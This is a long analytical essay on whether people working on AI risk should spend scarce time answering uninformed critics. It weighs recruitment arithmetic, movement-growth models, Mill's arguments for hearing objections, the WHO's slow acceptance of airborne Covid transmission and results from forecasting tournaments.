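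These figures depended on having plenty of time. Ord used a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. For a subgroup of leading researchers, the median date was 2050. He inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, and suggested that career advice might shift over those decades from movement building to gathering flexible resources, and finally to specialist technical work. Twelve of those years have passed, so someone who accepted his reasoning in 2014 should want a larger share of direct work today.

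A commenter on the essay doubted that persuasion could come first even then. The commenter wrote that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while only talking about it attracts people who like to talk. When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again in 2026, it polled readers on whether the movement should have put more into growth and less into research over the past decade. One respondent agreed slightly, saying the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems.

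In March 2026 Ord returned to the question of how much time is left in *Broad Timelines*, asking when AI would be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals and would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date was 2038, but his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval also stretched past 2050.

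When timelines are this uncertain, slow projects can still be worth doing. Ord lists projects that take years to pay off, including building a community, writing a book and training promising students, and says that most of them are worse than quicker options if only the next three years count. But he gave transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the deadline.

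He also argues, on the other side, that fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, so an hour of direct work is worth more now, and in some cases this outweighs the risk of finishing too late. Still, he suspects that the people already working on the problem bet too heavily on AI arriving early. If it arrives late, they may have lost influence by then because the upheaval they warned of hadn't come for so many years. They would then have more critics than they do today, and more need to be on speaking terms with them.

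### What a reply costs

People who defend leaving weak objections unanswered often cite the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini, who stated in January 2013 that refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. According to the account quoted in *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Brandolini had been reading the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and then watched a talk show on which Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attacked each other. He had not measured the ratio. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* calls the law a general observation, not an empirical fact, and prefers the weaker claim that refuting bullshit often takes more energy than creating it.

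*Disinformation From Within and Brandolini's Law* answers a 2,300-word article by a professor of epidemiology and biostatistics. By the writer's count, the reply took over 9,000 words to cover about 80% of what the writer considered disinformation in the article. At that rate, a complete reply would be about five times as long as the article, which is half the ratio in Brandolini's remark. This is a single case, chosen by someone who already thought the article very bad. Word counts may also understate the effort, since a word of careful refutation may take longer to write than a word of the original.

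Other studies measure something close to effort, but not effort itself. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) measured delay and found that the first check took more than a week for 32% of the political narratives that fact-checkers examined. By the time the median first check came out, people had already published 79% of the posts. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, also states that people can produce false claims faster than checkers can examine them one by one, but it gives no ratio.

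*The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (2020) complicates this argument. It found about as many tweets countering the false claims that linked 5G phone networks to Covid-19 as tweets spreading them. A large majority of the members of the public who objected did so without linking to a professional fact-check. The tweet counts don't show how long each tweet took to write, but the public evidently kept up with the misinformation on this topic without leaving the work to experts.

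Brandolini was also talking about people who don't care whether what they say is true, which describes insincere critics better than uninformed ones. Uninformed critics usually raise objections that many others have raised before. Suppose an objection takes ten minutes to write and a good answer takes a hundred, the ratio Brandolini gave. If fifty people make the same objection and each gets a link to the same answer, writing it took two minutes per objection, a fifth of the time each critic spent. Automated replies could reduce the time further.

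The same reasoning applies to *Superintelligence*. Two and a half years of full-time work is about 5,000 hours. If 100,000 people read the book (an invented figure), Bostrom spent three minutes per reader. The book is good evidence that carefully explaining the whole subject takes a lot of time, but poor evidence about how long it takes to answer one more person once that explanation exists.

Writing a fiftieth individual reply to the same weak objection is probably a bad use of an hour, but this is much less obvious for the first reply, which the other forty-nine critics can also read.

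### Who would otherwise do the work

*Do Not Start Arguments You Cannot Finish* is a blog post by someone who works in technical AI safety and is tired of arguing about it. At a British meetup of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, the writer overheard a younger member explaining the risk to a man who had hardly heard of it. The writer had been through the same conversation many times in five years and sat quietly. The writer thinks a book can do most of this explaining, and is very grateful to newer members who explain the risk about as well as the writer does and are not yet tired of it.

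This is only one person's experience, but it contradicts the premise that the same people would do both jobs. The newer member was not neglecting a research project, as far as anyone could tell, and she saved the researcher from having to talk to the man, so the community lost little or no direct work.

The post also describes a flight to California on which the writer avoided mentioning extinction to the woman in the next seat. The writer wanted a relaxed conversation, some reading and a nap. Even a full-time safety researcher who skips an hour of engagement may not spend that hour on research, since few people can do demanding technical work every waking hour. An argument in the evening doesn't reduce the community's research unless it leaves the researcher too tired the next day, which is a real possibility, judging by the post.

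The sensible way to divide the work is by comparative advantage, with each person doing the job they are better at relative to the others. Cotton-Barratt (2015) applies this idea in *How valuable is movement growth?* The people best at direct work should generally do it, and the people best at building the movement should do that. How much the community values each kind of work then matters mainly for people with mixed skills. A brilliant engineer who explains things badly should leave the critics alone even if the community needs more engagement, while a good teacher who writes mediocre code should probably answer them even if the community needs more research.

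Replies are harder to delegate when a critic will listen only to a senior researcher, or when a criticism, like Dai's, is so technical that only the people who made the plan can answer it. In these cases, the people with the least time have to reply themselves. But these critics tend to be influential or well informed, so the argument from opportunity cost gives the least support to ignoring them.

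The shortage of able people similarly raises the value of both a researcher's time and anything that produces another researcher. According to Ord, the field of AI governance barely existed ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners, which is still few for a problem of this size. But a new researcher may have to wait for a machine if computing power is the scarce resource, and more research may not help at all if political support is. The community has to know which resource it is short of before deciding that engaging critics takes too much time.

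### A recruitment example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose members of the community spend 20 hours on each uninformed critic and persuade one in 50 to join them. Recruiting one person then takes 1,000 hours. Suppose also that each recruit adds 900 useful hours of direct work a year.

With one year left, the community spends 1,000 hours to gain 900, so it should have spent those hours on direct work instead. With two years left, it gains 1,800 hours, 800 more than it spent. It breaks even at 1,000/900 years, or a little over 13 months. Only the time remaining differs between the two cases, since the critic and the size of the stakes are the same.

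Now suppose the community talks to newcomers instead. They have no position to defend, so assume that five hours with each is enough and that one in 20 joins. The community would then spend 100 hours per recruit.

| Audience | Hours per person | Share who join | Hours per recruit | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed critics | 20 | 1 in 50 | 1,000 | About 13 months |
| Newcomers | 5 | 1 in 20 | 100 | About 6 weeks |

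In 1,000 hours, the community can recruit one person from the critics or ten from the newcomers. Spending another 1,000 hours on critics would add one recruit, while moving the original 1,000 hours to newcomers would add nine. The choice of audience can therefore matter more than the total effort, and a community that finds engaging critics takes too much time may only need a different audience.

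The example leaves out the time needed to train recruits. In a 2015 talk, Rob Wiblin set out the case against growing the effective altruism movement, including the burden of onboarding new members. If each recruit needs 400 hours of a colleague's help, recruiting and training a former critic takes 1,400 hours, which the recruit needs almost 19 months to make up. For a former newcomer, the figures are 500 hours and nearly seven months. Training adds the same number of hours to both, so it narrows the proportional gap between them and makes a short deadline a much stronger argument against recruiting anyone.

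Other assumptions could move the result either way. A recruit who would have joined anyway adds nothing, while one who works at half the assumed rate takes twice as long to make up for the effort spent recruiting them. A converted critic might be unusually valuable, because they can explain to other doubters what changed their mind. The persuasion rates matter most, and people can measure those instead of guessing.

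An uncertain deadline weakens the case for recruiting less than one might expect. Ord estimated a 4 in 5 chance that at least five years remain, in which case a recruit who stays for all five adds 4,500 hours. Even if recruits added nothing whenever AI came sooner, the average would be 3,600 hours, more than three times as many as were spent on the critic. To argue against recruiting because of time alone, the community would have to be fairly sure that the deadline is very close.

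### How far growth can multiply

A recruit may also recruit others, and Cotton-Barratt offers a way to estimate the value of this. In the model, a movement grows as people hear of it and eventually levels off. Bringing in a few people early shifts the whole growth curve earlier, so the benefit is the time gained multiplied by the number of people still to join.

Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra members move growth forward by a day, so each of the 90,000 people still to join contributes one more day of work. That adds about 250 years of work, or 25 years for each extra member.

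That calculation includes no deadline. If the movement keeps gaining 10 people a day and a catastrophe comes after two years, only 7,300 people will have joined by then. Moving growth forward by a day now yields 7,300 days of work, or two years for each of the ten extra members, which is exactly the work they do themselves. The other 23 years are lost because they came from people who would have joined later. Faster growth would bring some of the multiplier back, but the example shows how much the value of movement building can depend on a distant future. Cotton-Barratt accepts that risks needing attention soon make direct work more valuable relative to growth.

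The model also separates awareness (how much people know about a movement) from inclination (how favourably they regard it). Publicity mostly raises awareness, and it can do harm by creating opponents. In another of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a controversial stunt brings in 300 people but puts off 1% of those who might eventually have joined. In a movement of 10,000, the loss looks like 100 people, but if the movement would have grown to a million, the loss is 10,000. An impatient reply to a critic could do similar damage on a smaller scale, so it may be better not to reply than to reply badly.

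In 2017 Cotton-Barratt also warned that large movements spend more of their time on communication and coordination, so a movement that doubles in size may achieve much less than twice as much. For some problems the best community could be quite small. A field that needs a few dozen exceptional researchers gains little from a thousand sympathisers, unless their support matters in some other way.

Sempere (2021), in the unfinished working paper *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, uses the mathematics of economic growth to model how a movement should divide its people among direct work, recruiting and earning money to do the most good over an unlimited future. Sempere proves that an even split between direct work and recruiting is almost never best in the long run, because the two grow at different rates and the share of labour going to one eventually falls towards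 zero relative to the other.

In the simplest case, where wages rise as fast as productivity, the choice between direct work and recruiting depends on whether (r − δ)/η is higher than the rate at which the movement grows or shrinks by itself. Here r is the yearly return on savings, δ is a discount rate that can include the yearly chance of losing everything, and η measures how quickly additional direct work becomes less useful. Elsewhere in the paper, Sempere uses 6% for r, 0.5% for δ and 1.1 for η, which gives 5%. That is higher than the −5% growth rate of a movement that loses 5% of its members a year, so such a movement should end up doing almost only direct work. With other values the answer is recruiting, and Sempere notes that massive investment in it is sometimes optimal under the model.

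The result is of limited use to people who fear a catastrophe within years. At a yearly hazard of 0.5%, the average wait for the disaster is 200 years, and the theorem describes where a movement ends up rather than what it should do this year.

A later version by Sempere and Trammell, *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, has a similar limitation. Its main result is that, under reasonable assumptions about recruiting, the size of a "patient" movement approaches a constant. A movement is patient if δ is less than r − γη, where γ is the yearly growth of labour productivity. If r is 6%, γ is 2% and η is 1.1, δ must be below 3.8%. A community that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% a year isn't patient in this sense, so the result doesn't apply to it. The people who make the argument from opportunity cost most urgently are often in this position.

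### Solutions that nobody adopts

A method for making AI safe does nothing if the companies that build AI refuse to use it and governments decline to require it, so we can't count hours of direct work and assume that more of them will make humanity safer. If s is the probability that researchers find a solution in time, and p is the probability that the people in charge adopt it once it exists, the chance of success is s × p.

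The table shows what happens in two invented cases when s or p rises by ten percentage points.

| s | p | Chance of success | If s rises by 10 points | If p rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% | 90% | 18% | 27% | 20% |

Research adds little when adoption is unlikely, because most of what researchers discover will go unused. When adoption is nearly certain, persuading the remaining doubters adds little, and the community should concentrate on finding something to adopt. If the probability of finding it and the probability of adoption are equally easy to raise, the community should work on whichever is lower.

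Raising p and finding a solution may not be equally easy. p can be low because nobody has yet explained the problem to the people in charge, in which case a few meetings could raise it a great deal. It can also be low because those people understand the problem and have strong reasons to ignore it, in which case explanations will not help. The comparison also depends on what counts as a solution. Campaigners who want to halt the development of advanced AI do not need a technical discovery, so their success depends almost entirely on p.

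Research can raise p as well as s, because a demonstration that works is persuasive. Cotton-Barratt thought that a lack of credible direct work was the main limit on attention to existential risks, and recommended projects that clearly show there is something useful to do, even over projects with a larger immediate effect. A researcher who ignores the critics and produces a convincing result may therefore persuade them more than one who replies to them. Cotton-Barratt also advised movements that depend on policy to be especially careful not to make opponents.

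Most uninformed critics have no influence on adoption, so persuading one of them does not change p, but a few have a great deal of influence. Suppose s is 50% and p is 10%, and one minister who rejects the whole idea could raise p to 30% by supporting it. If the odds of persuading the minister in twenty hours are the same 1 in 50, spending that time raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points on average. To match that, twenty hours of research would have to raise s by two percentage points, which very few researchers could expect.

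## The risk of ignoring a critic who is right

The minister example assumes that the community has found a solution that works. If the solution would actually make AI more dangerous, every hour spent persuading the minister to adopt it does harm, and higher stakes make that harm greater. Anyone who cites the stakes as a reason to stop listening to objections must therefore also count the stakes as a reason to listen.

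People who warn about AI already make a similar argument to everyone else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less it should take for a warning to get a serious hearing. One of its examples is the engineers whose warnings NASA dismissed before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986. The principle is also a reason to listen to a critic who warns that the community's own plan could end in disaster, though it is less of a reason to listen to one who says there is nothing to worry about.

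Anyone could abuse this principle by describing a big enough disaster, however unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Critics of the community likewise need to give some reason to think that its plan might really backfire.

### Mill's reasons when the critic is ignorant

The best-known case for hearing objections is *On Liberty* (1859), by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. His four reasons concern what the listener loses, so they are also relevant to a researcher who ignores a critic's email, even though Mill was attacking governments and societies that silence people. The rejected opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth that the accepted opinion leaves out. People who never have to defend a true opinion come to hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it. They may also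 forget what it means.

The chance that a critic is right is a weaker reason to listen when the critic is uninformed. Someone who has read nothing about AI may correctly believe that it will not kill everyone, but the community learns nothing from that belief unless the critic has a reason it has not considered. People who don't know the case for AI risk are less likely to have such a reason.

The point about partial truth holds up best, because a person who is ignorant of one subject usually knows another. Mill's example is Rousseau, who attacked eighteenth-century civilisation when nearly every educated person admired it. Mill thought the admirers were closer to the truth than Rousseau but were missing the part he had. A manager at a power company may know nothing about instrumental convergence and still notice a mistake about electricity grids in an AI takeover scenario.

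Mill wanted people to hear objections in their most persuasive form, from someone who believes them and argues as hard as possible, so that their own beliefs would not become prejudices. Uninformed critics believe their objections but rarely know the strongest versions, so an informed dissenter is more useful for this purpose. Answering common objections is still good practice for new members of the community, who may not have thought them through, but veterans gain little from answering the same ones again.

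A critic's ignorance may even help members of a group remember what their beliefs mean. Members who talk only to each other can use a word such as "misaligned" for years without noticing that they disagree about its meaning, and a stranger who asks what it means will quickly expose the disagreement. Mill admired Socrates for questioning people until they found that they attached no definite meaning to opinions they had picked up from others.

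None of this requires every member to answer every critic. Mill considered the suggestion that a few specialists could answer objections for everybody. He replied that they could do so only if people were free to state the objections, and that nobody could know an answer was satisfactory unless the objectors had a chance to show that it wasn't. A standing answer page gives critics that chance only if somebody reads their replies.

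Mill also answered people who wanted to protect certain beliefs from criticism because they thought society needed them. He wrote that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion", and just as open to dispute as its truth. The same goes for the claim that the danger is too urgent to leave time for objections, which is true only if the danger is real and near, as many critics deny. Mill accepts that people may act on a belief that others remain free to contradict, so a community can act on its best estimate of the danger, but it can't use that estimate to show that the estimate needs no checking.

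### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Since the argument may contain a mistake, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true.

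In Ord and colleagues' example, the report's argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed adds about one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical research which suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

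Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, could create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. An influential safety analysis in 1999 put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would make the chance of a mistake somewhere about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

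The collider had been running for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a real gap in its safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence that such collisions are harmless. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the safety case's conclusion held.

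The argument applies with more force as the estimate gets smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If the reasoning behind that number had a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and there was a one in a billion chance of disaster if the reasoning was wrong, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger.

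Ord and colleagues wrote about very low estimates, but they note that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates in the same way. In an invented example, an AI catastrophe is 99% likely if someone's argument is sound and 5% likely if it is unsound.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 10% | 14% |

Suppose catastrophe is 99% likely if this argument is right and 5% likely if it is wrong. People who are 80% sure of the argument should then be about 80% sure of catastrophe, not 99%. But a critic who cut their confidence in the argument from 80% to 10% would still leave them with a 14% chance of catastrophe, which is more than enough reason to work on preventing it. Objections that the danger doesn't exist may therefore change less than either side expects, unless they also lower the 5%.

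A critic also has to say where the argument goes wrong. Ord and colleagues discuss the complaint that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. The same applies to a critic who says only that the community might be mistaken, because the community could also be underestimating the danger.

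Whether an outsider can find a flaw depends on the kind of flaw, as three errors described in *Probing the Improbable* show. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Anyone who saw both programs could have noticed that. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test, Castle Bravo, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Only a critic who knew some nuclear physics could have warned them. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without allowing for heat from radioactive decay. No critic could have corrected him, because radioactive decay was still unknown.

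### The wrong danger or the wrong remedy

A mistaken argument can also lead people to focus on the wrong danger. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that existential risk researchers favour speculative dangers such as AI over better-documented ones such as climate change, partly because the researchers can tell a more complete story about how AI would kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp think researchers should ask how much each process adds, directly or indirectly, to the overall likelihood of extinction. AI systems have become far more capable since they first made this argument, so less of the case for AI risk now depends on speculation. Their point about method still holds, because it is easy to underrate a danger that kills people through a long chain of other failures.

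Mistakes about the remedy can be worse than mistakes about the danger. Suppose a plan lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points if the thinking behind it is right, and raises it by three if the thinking is wrong. The plan helps on average only if the thinking is more than 60% likely to be right. At 80% it lowers the risk by one point, while at 50% it raises the risk by half a point. A critic who lowers the community's confidence from 80% to 50% has shown that it should drop the plan, although the same loss of confidence might not affect its decision to work on the danger.

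Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger created by responding to a threat. Their main historical example is the threat of sudden nuclear war, which the United States used to justify letting the president order a launch alone. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. On AI, they object that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping the technology. A critic who has never heard of the orthogonality thesis can also ask why the plan is to build a dangerous technology carefully, and the community needs a good answer.

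Finding a flaw in the community's plan could be worth an enormous amount of research. Suppose correcting the flaw lowers the risk by one percentage point, and an hour of research lowers it by one in a billion. Finding the flaw is then worth ten million hours of research. At six minutes per objection, someone could read 100 million objections in that time, and would lower the risk as much as the research if just one of them revealed the flaw. Even if research were a thousand times more effective, so that a thousand full-time researchers could eliminate all the risk in about six months, someone could read 100,000 objections to find the flaw and still do as much good as by spending the time on research.

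These figures overstate the benefit of reading critics. Reading them helps only if the community would not have found the flaw anyway, the reader recognises it, and colleagues act on it. Reading so many bad objections may also make a good one harder to recognise. Someone who has read nine weak versions of an argument is likely to dismiss the tenth before noticing that it is better.

### Nearly ten years of public comments

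Holden Karnofsky's career gave him unusual experience of how often unexpected critics offer something new. He co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and publishes its reasoning, and later helped run Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes include AI risk. In 2007 he accused large foundations of extraordinary arrogance for keeping their reasoning private. At the time, he believed useful knowledge was so widely spread that nobody could predict who would have it.

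By 2017, after nearly a decade of publishing his organisations' reasoning in detail, he had changed his mind. He could hardly think of a case where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new consideration and changed the organisations' views. Plenty of criticism had changed their views, but most of it came from a small number of people who followed the work closely, knew the subject well and usually had some relationship with the staff. Other people's comments tended to be reasonable but familiar, seemingly unreasonable, or hard to understand. He also saw greater downsides to public argument than he once had, because some people quote others in bad faith and a careless reply can damage relations with the best critics.

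This is good evidence for giving uninformed critics little time, especially as it comes from someone who had expected the opposite. But Karnofsky acknowledged that the outside critics might have been right and that his organisations might have been unable to learn from them, since people who have spent years in one framework find it hard to learn from those who don't share it. He also gave a less flattering explanation for his change of mind, which was that he had wanted openness when he was an outsider who couldn't get information, and wanted it less as an insider who could. He thought this was part of the reason, but not the main part.

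The possibility that Karnofsky's organisations failed to learn is serious, because he and his colleagues decided which comments were new and important. If they wrongly dismissed a good one, it would be missing from his count. Ten years is also a short time to look for rare events. If a very valuable comment arrived once a decade on average, the chance of receiving none in any given ten years would be about 37%. A charity evaluator could probably recover from missing one such comment, but people trying to prevent extinction might not.

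Readers who replied to Karnofsky raised a different problem. Public writing attracts some people who study the work and get in touch, and by the time their criticism is useful they have become insiders. If Karnofsky counts them as insiders, public writing looks useless even though it brought them in. One reader drew a comparison with Y Combinator, a start-up investor that reads about ten thousand applications a year and doesn't care whether the applicants have connections. A rival that gets only poor proposals through its website shouldn't conclude that open applications don't work, because good founders may not bother with a form they expect nobody to take seriously.

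Karnofsky agreed that public writing can produce future critics, but thought this was a reason to publish enough to interest them, not to answer everyone. He had already published lists of open questions and asked for help with them. He doubted that people without much background would raise many new considerations, based on that experience and on imagining what advice he would have given if he had stayed in finance. Another reader was unconvinced, because people commonly become less open to correction as they gain influence, and explain this in various ways.

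Karnofsky still continued to write in public. It helped people understand his views, and some of them later became informed critics. He wondered how the next generation of such critics would develop if every serious conversation were private. He also found that writing clarified his own thinking. Several readers added that the published research had saved them a great deal of work, a benefit to others that he had said little about.

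He also saved time on long critiques by reading the summary first and continuing only if he found something worth addressing. An uninformed critic with one good point can pass that test by stating it in the summary.

### How a group can insulate itself

A community that relies on a few informed critics is in trouble if they all think alike or are afraid to speak. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen (2018) distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside criticism. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, often by accident, as when people get their news from friends with similar opinions. In an echo chamber, members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and the beliefs they must share to belong include reasons to distrust outsiders.

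Hearing the missing arguments can burst a bubble, but may only strengthen an echo chamber. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of all outsiders and will make them call the cult's members lunatics. Whenever an outsider does so, the leader's prediction comes true, and the followers trust the leader more.

A community that leaves uninformed critics unanswered risks creating a bubble, which it can repair by reading what it missed. It moves towards an echo chamber if it also teaches its members that outsiders disagree only out of ignorance, bias or greed. Yampolskiy's list of non-experts, wrong experts and professional sceptics encourages this, because it gives readers a reason to distrust critics before hearing their objections. Critics can do the same by telling their readers that anyone who warns of extinction is trying to sell something.

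Nguyen thinks some distrust is justified. People cannot check most specialist claims themselves, so they have to rely on rough signs of who is reliable, and an anti-Nazi during the rise of the Nazi party would have been right to distrust most people around them. He objects to distrusting people merely because they are outsiders. He also warns against taking comfort in agreement among people selected for agreeing. If you choose advisers because they believe in the Paleo diet, their unanimous praise of it should not make you much more confident. Agreement among safety researchers should be discounted somewhat for the same reason.

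Informed critics can also be afraid to speak. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were criticising their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). When the first version came out, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Cremer wrote in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. She said some people told them that the field welcomed criticism and then tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending funders. Many others thanked them in private but would not have dared to write the paper themselves.

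Cremer did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, and several funders replied that they were not. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help pay for critical work, and someone at Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had given the warning did not speak for the organization. Another reader on the forum thought the paper had met resistance because it was poorly argued, covering too many subjects and ignoring the standard case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp answered that they had meant to list open questions, and that nobody expects papers on the other side to address every counterargument.

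The same reader thought funders were right to withdraw support from people who consistently make bad arguments, but admitted that people who hold the prevailing view have trouble telling whether a criticism is wrong or merely opposes their view. Cremer's post is one side's account of conversations that mostly took place in private. But researchers who expect punishment will keep quiet even if the funders' assurances are sincere, and those researchers are the informed critics that Karnofsky found most useful. Outsiders usually know less, but they have no grant or job in the field to lose.

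### Airborne transmission of Covid-19

Early in 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) had to advise people on how the new coronavirus spread. If it travelled in droplets that soon fell to the ground, people needed to keep their distance and clean surfaces. If it also travelled in aerosols, fine particles that can hang in the air for hours, they needed ventilation too. Al Jazeera's *Two years of COVID* reports that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the virus airborne at a press conference that February, then took it back minutes later after a hushed conversation with a colleague. On 28 March, according to the timeline in *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, the WHO stated as a "FACT" that Covid-19 was not airborne.

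Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist, was already gathering people who disagreed. Nature's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022), by the journalist Dyani Lewis, reports that the group included aerosol scientists, infectious-disease specialists and ventilation engineers. They emailed the WHO on 1 April. The WHO telephoned within an hour and held a video conference two days later. According to Medical Brief, which summarised the article, the participants included a guidance group of some 40 clinicians, and Morawska presented evidence that people had caught the virus at distances greater than the one metre the WHO recommended.

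The WHO kept its position. In July, 239 scientists backed a public appeal to recognise airborne transmission, and in a briefing on 9 July the WHO partly acknowledged the possibility but still stressed droplets. According to a headline in Nature, the WHO took two years to say that Covid-19 was airborne. Nogrady (2024), in *The World Health Organization was criticized for being too slow to classify*, reports that virologists now accept that the virus spreads mostly through small airborne particles, and that the WHO has since changed its terminology for such diseases.

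In the WHO's defence, the epidemiologist May Chu told Nature that it tends to be conservative so as not to publish advice that later proves wrong. That would have been a good reason to say in March that nobody knew yet. Instead, the WHO called its denial a fact, which left no room for error, and the argument behind the denial contained one. Scientific American's *A Fight About Viruses in the Air Is Finally Over* reports that officials counted particles as airborne only if they measured five microns or less, a limit with no basis in modern science. The possible errors also had very different consequences. If the WHO had advised ventilation and the critics had been wrong, people would have opened some windows unnecessarily.

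The table applies several possible sorting rules to Morawska's group.

| Whom to hear | Would the rule have let the group in? |
|---|---|
| People with credentials in infection control | Not the aerosol scientists or the engineers |
| People who know the main arguments for the official view | Yes, because they could say what was wrong with it |
| A small circle of critics whom the organisation already trusts | Probably not |
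| Anyone with enough scientific supporters | Yes in July, less clearly in April |
| Anyone who disputes a specific premise of the advice and gives evidence | Yes, in April |

Counting supporters would also have admitted the Great Barrington Declaration, in which scientists opposed lockdowns later that year. The rule about specific premises works better because it applies to the objection itself, so it can admit a critic who knows nothing else about the subject. It still admits some people who are wrong. Morawska's group is an easy case because we now know it was right, and journalists seldom write long articles about outsiders who took up a meeting and were wrong.

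Morawska and her colleagues were informed dissenters from other fields who knew the case for droplets and rejected it. The episode shows the danger of confusing such people with uninformed critics, but it is not evidence that the WHO should have answered everyone who wrote to it.

The WHO let the group in within an hour. The trouble came afterwards, when infection-control clinicians had to judge a claim about aerosol physics. A community that reads an objection can make the same mistake by asking its own members to judge it. Ord and colleagues recommend independent checks to guard against such errors. If a critic says that a takeover scenario misunderstands power grids, an AI researcher can forward the objection to a grid engineer who has no stake in the argument. That takes the researcher a few minutes, and the engineer is much more likely to know whether the critic is right.

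## Whether engagement changes minds about AI risk

A grid engineer who confirms a critic's objection can correct the community's takeover scenario, but that does not change what the critic thinks about AI. The recruitment example used invented rates at which critics and newcomers join the community, but researchers have measured how people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe change after they hear the arguments. Well-informed sceptics hardly changed their estimates in eight weeks of discussion, while people who knew little about AI risk often changed theirs in about an hour.

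### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the chances of disasters, and the organisers gave them incentives to predict well and to persuade one another.

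*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI specialist saw a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion had not materially changed either group's views.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction before the tournament, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little for even a smart person to absorb them. If he was right, some of the superforecasters began as uninformed critics.

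By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and in September the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

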